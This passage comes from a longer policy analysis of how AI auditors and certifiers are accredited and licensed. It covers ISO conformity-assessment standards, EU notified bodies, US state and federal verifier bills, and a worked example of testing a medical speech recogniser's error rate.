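Suppose a published standard allowed medical speech recognisers to get at most 5 per cent of drug names wrong. A laboratory would play recordings to a recogniser and count its errors. A certifier would compare the result with the limit and issue a certificate if the recogniser met it. An accreditation body would check that the laboratory and the certifier were competent. ISO and its partner for electrical standards, the IEC, publish rules for all three kinds of organisation.

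ISO/IEC 17025 requires a laboratory to show that its staff are competent and its methods suit their purpose, and to estimate the uncertainty in its measurements. A laboratory that reports that a product passed must have decided beforehand how to treat results close to the limit. A recogniser with a measured error rate of 4.6 per cent might pass under one rule and fail under another that demanded a safety margin, so buyers need to know which rule the laboratory used. Laboratories must also compare their results with those of other laboratories where they can.

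ISO/IEC 17065 covers certifiers of products, processes and services. Under the standard, the person who evaluates a product may not also decide whether to certify it. The certifier may not design or sell the products it certifies, or advise clients on how to make them. If a certified product stops meeting the requirements, the certifier must act, for example by suspending the certificate.

ISO/IEC 17011 covers accreditation bodies, which examine a laboratory's or certifier's records, watch its staff at work, and reassess it at least every five years, with checks at most two years apart. Accreditation bodies may not sell the services they accredit others to provide.

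| Organisation | Main standard it has to meet | What it can suspend or withdraw |
|---|---|---|
| Testing laboratory | ISO/IEC 17025 | Its own test reports |
| Product certifier | ISO/IEC 17065 | A product's certificate |
| Certifier of AI management | ISO/IEC 17021-1, with ISO/IEC 42006 | An organisation's certificate |
| Accreditation body | ISO/IEC 17011 | A laboratory's or certifier's accreditation |
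| Association of accreditation bodies | Its members' agreement | A member's international recognition |

An accreditation body that loses confidence in a certifier can suspend it or narrow the range of work it is accredited to do, but cannot directly cancel a maker's certificate. ISO only writes the standards, so it cannot suspend anyone. None of the bodies in the table can order a dangerous product off the market, which takes a government or a buyer with a strong contract.

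Accreditation always applies to a stated kind of work, so a firm's accreditation to certify how companies manage AI does not show that it can test speech recognisers. ISO/IEC 42006, published in July 2025, adds requirements for firms that certify AI management, such as AI expertise on the audit team. Certification had started before that standard was final. ANAB, the American accreditation body, had accredited its first certifier of AI management ten months earlier.

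Certifiers usually pay for their accreditation, so the conflict of interest between maker and certifier can recur between certifier and accreditor. Each EU country limits this risk by allowing only one national accreditation body, which must not operate for profit. The United States has several private ones, and a certifier unhappy with one can apply to another. Accreditors also check only samples of a certifier's work, at long intervals, so they are better at finding bad procedures than bad certificates.

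Still, separating the roles is valuable. The certifier does not normally write the standard it applies, and an outside body can remove the certifier. The AIUC-1 scheme for AI agents separates the roles much less, because AIUC fills most of them itself.

### Europe's notified bodies

The EU adds public authorities to this system. A national authority assesses a certifier and reports it to the European Commission. The certifier then becomes a notified body and can approve products for the whole EU market. TÜV Rheinland approved PIP's breast implants as a notified body.

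The EU's AI Act uses the same arrangement for some high-risk AI systems. A national authority checks the independence and competence of any organization that applies to become a certifier, or "notified body", often relying on its accreditation. The Commission and other member states can object before the notified body starts work. The authority can later restrict, suspend or withdraw the body's status, and the Commission can do so if the authority fails to act. The notified body can suspend the certificates it issues, which last at most four or five years depending on the type of system.

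Few AI systems will go through all this. For most of the stand-alone uses that the Act classes as high-risk, such as hiring and credit scoring, the provider assesses its own system. Notified bodies will mainly assess certain biometric systems and AI in products that already need outside approval, such as many medical devices. The EU has postponed the high-risk duties to December 2027 for stand-alone systems and August 2028 for AI in regulated products, so there is no record yet of how well notified bodies judge AI under the Act.

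The Act covers components but does not grade them. A company that supplies a component for a high-risk system must agree in writing to give the system's provider the information and technical access it needs. Suppliers of free, open-source components are exempt unless the component is a general-purpose model. An open-source name-recognition model on a public website could therefore be used in a high-risk system without such an agreement.

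### Licensed private verifiers

American proposals draw on "regulatory markets", an idea that Jack Clark, then at OpenAI, and the legal scholar Gillian Hadfield published in 2019. Governments would set the outcomes they wanted, such as a maximum accident rate, and license private regulators to achieve them. Each AI company would have to choose and pay one of these regulators. The regulators would compete to find cheaper and better methods, and a government could revoke the licence of any that failed to maintain standards. Clark and Hadfield argued that governments could not attract enough technical talent or write detailed rules fast enough to keep up with AI.

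Fathom, an American non-profit, has promoted a version in which the private bodies are called independent verification organisations (IVOs). It sponsored California's Senate Bill 813, which Telecompaper's *Californian law-makers back voluntary AI safety framework with third-party checks* (2026) describes as a voluntary framework. An early version of the bill offered certified developers a defence in injury lawsuits, which would have made a certificate valuable even to a company with no interest in safety. Xinhua's report on the final law, *California enacts new AI auditing laws* (2026), mentions criteria for designating IVOs but no such defence.

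Governor Gavin Newsom signed the bill on 9 September 2026, together with Assembly Bill 1405, which creates a state registry of AI auditors. The registry must open by 1 January 2029. From then on, only registered auditors may carry out a "covered AI audit", which both laws define as an assessment of internal controls, processes or systems needed to comply with state law. A registry lets the state find auditors and exclude them, but it is not accreditation unless somebody also examines how well they audit.

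The Business Software Alliance, a trade association, objected that California was creating its own auditing regime while national and international standards were still developing. OpenAI supported both bills, Xinhua reports. The concern is reasonable for companies that sell in fifty states, but waiting is also a problem, because existing state laws will require audits before an international standard for them is ready.

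Two federal proposals would go further by making licensed verifiers compulsory for some developers. Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, published a discussion draft in June, the U.S. House of Representatives' *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (2026). Under the draft, the director of a federal centre for AI standards would license the IVOs. In July, they and four colleagues introduced a narrower bill, the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), under which a new under secretary in the Department of Commerce would license them.

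Under both texts, each would-be IVO writes its own plan, setting out the benchmarks and methods it wants to use and how it will keep them up to date. Before granting a licence, the official must find every part of the plan adequate and the applicant independent of the AI industry. The official must revoke the licence if, for instance, the IVO's plan turns out to be misleading, its methods become obsolete or it loses its independence.

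The under secretary would also have to revoke the licence if models that the IVO had verified failed to reach "acceptable levels of catastrophic risk mitigation". The July bill makes an exception if the IVO had reported the weakness and recommended an adequate remedy, and the developer had failed to carry it out. This is fairer than the June draft, which could have punished an IVO for a developer's inaction. But it also gives IVOs a reason to list every weakness they can think of, as businesses in California post cancer warnings to avoid lawsuits.

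Verifiers would find it hard to apply the standard itself. A model is acceptable if its expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. Catastrophic risk means the risk of a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or does over $1 billion of damage. Suppose a verifier expresses all benefits and harms in money, and a model brings $5 billion of benefits a year. If the verifier sees a 4 per cent annual chance of a $100 billion disaster, the expected loss is $4 billion a year and the model passes. A second verifier who puts the chance at 6 per cent would fail it. No available test could show which verifier was right, and many people would reject both the method and a 4 per cent chance of disaster. Clark and Hadfield's example of an accident rate is far easier to check, at least when accidents are common enough for the rate to be measured.

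The July bill provides some checks on verifiers. At least every six months, IVOs must report to the government and the developer at the same time, so the developer cannot ask for changes before officials see the report. The under secretary can order another assessment to reproduce an earlier finding, much as engineers in Gujarat repeated auditors' readings. However, the bill does not require this for a fixed share of reports. An IVO that finds an imminent catastrophic risk must tell the Secretary of Commerce within 72 hours, and only the secretary could then suspend the model.

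Both texts protect licensed IVOs from almost all lawsuits over catastrophes involving models they assessed. The one exception is for deaths and serious injuries caused by an IVO's wilful misconduct, which the victim must prove by clear and convincing evidence. If an IVO lied about a model that later did $2 billion of damage to banks without injuring anyone, the banks could not sue the IVO, though it could still lose its licence.

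The definition of wilful misconduct comes from a law that shields makers and suppliers of vaccines and other emergency medical products. The June draft copied that law so closely that victims would have had to describe misconduct relating to a "covered countermeasure" they had received. The July bill dropped this requirement.

Supporters of immunity argue that without it nobody would apply for a licence, because no private firm could survive a claim for billions. Jeffrey Voas raised a similar worry about software laboratories in the 1990s. But immunity removes one of the few financial penalties for careless work. Gabriel Weil's proposal to put insurers' money at risk would do nearly the opposite. Capping damages and requiring insurance would leave verifiers with something to lose without bankrupting them.

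The July bill covers a much narrower set of companies than the draft. The draft would have required a licensed IVO for any developer of frontier models with more than $500 million in revenue the previous year. The bill requires one only for developers that, over three years, took in more than $5 billion and spent at least $10 billion on AI development. The bill's deadline also starts to run only after the first IVO with room for a client is licensed, whereas the draft set a one-year deadline whether or not any IVO existed by then. The bill's timing is more realistic, but the duty would never begin if no organization qualified for a licence.

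### Auditors who need no licence

The July bill also has a middle tier, for developers that over three years took in more than $50 million and spent at least $1 billion on AI development. They would need only an annual audit by a third party, which would not need a licence. A competent audit firm could start at once, but it would check only whether the developer followed its own published safety framework. An IVO would judge whether the framework was good enough. The largest developers would need both the audit and the IVO's assessment, and frontier developers below the middle tier would need neither.

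Illinois has already passed the simpler kind of audit law. *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026) calls it the first state to require large AI developers to hire an independent auditor each year. Governor JB Pritzker signed the law, Senate Bill 315, in early July. According to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026), it takes effect on 1 January 2027, and the audits start a year later. It covers frontier-model developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue, and penalties are up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones.

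The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, in the engrossed version printed before final passage, requires an auditor to have "demonstrated competence", including experience with experts in the safety of frontier models. The auditor and the developer may not have a financial interest in each other, and the fee cannot depend on the result. The auditor must also follow "generally accepted auditing standards". Accountants have spent decades agreeing on theirs, but nobody has yet settled on standards for AI safety audits. In practice, the developer would first decide whether an auditor was competent, and a court or the state's attorney general might review that choice later.

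*A. 11636* (2026), a bill introduced in the New York State Assembly in July, is a compromise between the two. Until the end of 2028, developers could choose any verifier that had no financial ties to them, even though no one would have accredited it. From 2029, they could choose only verifiers accredited by a state office. The office would have until July 2028 to write rules for granting and revoking accreditation, and could temporarily bar a verifier's staff from taking jobs with frontier developers. This would give regulators at most about 18 months of audits to learn from before they set the rules.

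New York's verifiers would also check whether a developer's public statements about catastrophic risk contradicted their findings. They would have to judge whether the developer's redactions in the documents the law requires were justified under the law, whereas METR, at Anthropic, could disclose that the company had redacted important evidence.

A bill that Anthropic drafted and circulated in Congress, published by Politico in October 2026, would let evaluators work without a licence. The government could block a model only by showing a court that it posed an imminent catastrophic risk. Open entry would increase the supply of evaluators and prevent officials from excluding critical ones. But it would also admit lenient ones, and the models of certifiers described earlier suggest that some developers would look for them. The voluntary White House accord of 29 September 2026 also calls for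 outside audits without defining who is qualified to do them, so a company could satisfy it by hiring METR or a consultancy that had never tested a model.

Since 2023, New York City has enforced a law requiring employers that use certain automated hiring tools to get an independent bias audit, but the auditor needs no accreditation. *Null Compliance* (Wright, Muenster and colleagues, 2024) examined 391 employers and found audit reports from only 18. Some of the others may not have used a tool the law covered, and employers had wide discretion to decide whether it covered theirs. The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right* (2026) concludes that the law was probably too narrow to change employers' behaviour much. Better auditors would not have fixed that, so accreditation cannot replace a clear duty to be audited.

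The table sets out the main differences between these arrangements.

| Law or proposal | Who approves the assessor | Who chooses the tests or methods | Who can revoke approval | Legal protection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Great American AI Act (draft) | Director of a federal AI centre | Each IVO, with the director's approval | The director | IVO immune from most claims |
| FRONTIER Act, licensed IVOs | Commerce under secretary | Each IVO, with the under secretary's approval | The under secretary | IVO immune from most claims |
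| FRONTIER Act, compliance audits | Nobody | The auditor, using accepted methods | Nobody | None |
| New York A. 11636 | Nobody until 2029, then a state office | The verifier, within the office's rules | The state office | None |
| Illinois SB 315 | Nobody | The auditor, using accepted standards | Nobody | None in the audit provisions |
| EU AI Act, notified bodies | National authority | EU requirements, supported by common technical standards | National authority or the Commission | No immunity |

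Of the American bills in the table, only Illinois's has become law. LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) shows that the House sent the FRONTIER Act to two committees on 23 July, with no further action by early September. If the bill does not pass before the current Congress ends on 3 January 2027, its sponsors will have to reintroduce it. The New York bill went to an Assembly committee on 29 July, and would also have to be reintroduced if the legislature has not passed it by the end of 2026.

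A federal law could also override the state laws. The Foundation for American Innovation's *The FRONTIER Act Is Congress's Best*, a think-tank commentary, says the June draft drew heavy criticism for overriding state rules. That draft would have stopped states from regulating the development of any AI model. The July bill is narrower, but according to the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026), it would still bar states from imposing new duties on developers for catastrophic-risk transparency, outside audits or incident reporting. The summary names Illinois's law as a target. If the bill passes, Illinois's auditors could lose their legal role after completing few or no audits.

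### Certifying people, methods or firms

In its 2025 roadmap for third-party AI assurance, the British government compared three options: certifying or registering individual professionals, certifying the processes they use, and accrediting the firms that employ them.

The government chose to begin with professionals. It argued that certifying processes would be premature because few agreed standards for AI assurance exist and methods change quickly. Accrediting firms has the same problem, since an accreditation body needs a standard to check a firm against. A professional scheme can start with general skills and ethics and add specialisms later. The government therefore planned to bring together professional and standards bodies to develop a code of ethics, a description of the skills assessors need, and guidance on the information assessors need from companies.

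This reasoning is sound for a broad audit, where the result depends heavily on judgement. An assessor who interviews a developer's staff must know what to ask and recognise an evasive answer. The reasoning is weaker for a test of a single component. Even a well-qualified engineer will get a poor estimate of an error rate from two recorded consultations, which is what Ontario used. A buyer of speech recognisers gains more from an approved test and a laboratory that runs it properly than from the tester's qualifications.

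Professional registration also has a practical limit, because a firm that pressures someone into signing a false report can hire a replacement after the regulator strikes that person off. New York's bill would require an assessment of both the expertise of a verifier's staff and the firm's ability to handle conflicts of interest. That approach makes more sense when a firm's income depends on keeping its clients.

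### Public inspectors, a standards board or competition

People who favour public inspectors point out that such inspectors have no client to please. They can have legal powers of entry and access to secret information about weapons, which matters for assessing whether a model could help someone build a weapon. The public can also hold them accountable through elected officials, at least in principle.

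Public employment does not guarantee strictness or skill, however. Los Angeles's restaurant inspectors did not depend on restaurants for business, but they still inflated scores to spare them lower grades. The FAA had authority over Boeing but too little expertise and staff to use it well, so it delegated most of the certification work on the 737 MAX to Boeing's employees. The same outcome is likely in AI because developers pay far more than governments do. A government may also be a large customer of the companies it inspects, or want them to beat foreign rivals.

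Supporters of private competition reply that several verifiers can try different methods, and that good methods will spread. Licensed firms can also pay market salaries. But the developer chooses which verifier to hire, so competition may reward leniency more than skill unless a regulator can detect the difference. The threat of revoking a licence is also weaker when few firms hold one. If three IVOs served all the largest developers and the government closed one, the other two would have to take on 50% more work, so officials would hesitate to close it, and the IVOs would know that. After Arthur Andersen collapsed in 2002, the number of large accounting firms fell from five to four, and regulators have worried about losing another ever since. The July bill at least requires an annual report on the number, capacity and independence of IVOs, which could help officials notice the problem early.

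Letting each verifier propose its own tests also makes grades harder to compare. If one laboratory gives a B to recognisers with error rates up to 5 per cent and another allows 8 per cent, buyers cannot compare their labels, and makers will prefer the second laboratory. Having a variety of tests is useful while nobody knows the best way to examine a frontier developer, but it is mostly harmful once a category of products needs one scale that everybody can read.

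An audit standards board could supply that scale. Manheim, Martin and colleagues argue in *The Necessity of AI Audit Standards Boards* (2024) that fixed standards would soon be out of date, and that a standing board should keep revising what auditors must do. Its standards would give meaning to phrases such as "generally accepted auditing standards" in Illinois's law. Auditors could still compete on price and speed, but a developer could not choose an auditor for its easier test.

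The accounting industry shows how such a board could fail. The people with the most expertise often work for the companies with the most at stake, so a board could write rules that suit the largest developers. Rules also do little without inspection. The American board that oversees company auditors can inspect and fine firms, but still finds many poorly supported audits. A board that only published standards would probably do worse.

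The three approaches can be combined, as the ENERGY STAR programme does to some extent. The government sets the requirements and decides which accreditation bodies to recognise, while private laboratories and certifiers compete for manufacturers' business. Congress could adapt this for AI by having a board set the tests and a public agency repeat a random share of them. It would still need to give somebody the power to remove a bad certifier quickly, and protect that decision from pressure by developers.

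### What accreditation would mean for a component

None of the American laws or bills described here would grade a component. The federal, Illinois and New York measures assess how a large developer manages catastrophic risk. The federal and Illinois texts define a frontier model as one trained with more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations. By a rough estimate, training the largest original version of RoBERTa took about 4.5 × 10²¹, so the threshold is some 20,000 times higher. A name-recognition model could have tens of millions of downloads and still not be covered by these rules. The definition of catastrophic risk also excludes harm from a frontier model combined with other software if the model did not materially contribute to the harm, so many failures in how a model is integrated into a product would not count.

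California's laws might apply to more kinds of AI, because they cover audits needed to comply with state law. But if no law requires a maker to test its speech recogniser, a laboratory that tests it for a voluntary label would probably not be doing a covered audit and so would not need to register.

A component label could use the existing ISO system without a new law. An evaluation authority would apply for accreditation as a laboratory under ISO/IEC 17025, and also as a product certifier under ISO/IEC 17065 if it issued the grades itself. The accreditation body would need people who understood machine learning, and it would have to examine the withheld test set without leaking it. ISO's rules already require accreditation bodies to keep information confidential, but every extra person who sees the data adds some risk. To reduce that risk, the body's assessors could inspect only a random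 sample of the recordings, on the authority's premises.

The hardest requirement still to be met is a published standard for each category of component. The standard for medical transcription, for example, would have to define what counts as a wrong drug name and specify how many names a test needs and which clinics the recordings should come from. Until such standards exist, an accreditation body could confirm that a laboratory followed its own method carefully, but not that two laboratories' grades meant the same thing.

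Comparisons between laboratories could then show whether accreditation was working. An accreditation body could send five laboratories the same recogniser and the same recordings of 4,000 drug names. Their error counts should be almost identical, since only the marking can differ. Next, each laboratory would test the recogniser on 4,000 names from its own recordings. If the true error rate were 4 per cent and errors were independent, about 95 per cent of results would fall between 3.4 and 4.6 per cent. A laboratory that reported 6 per cent would almost certainly have harder recordings, a different definition of an error or a fault in its procedure. The accreditation body could find out which and suspend the laboratory from that category until it had fixed the problem.
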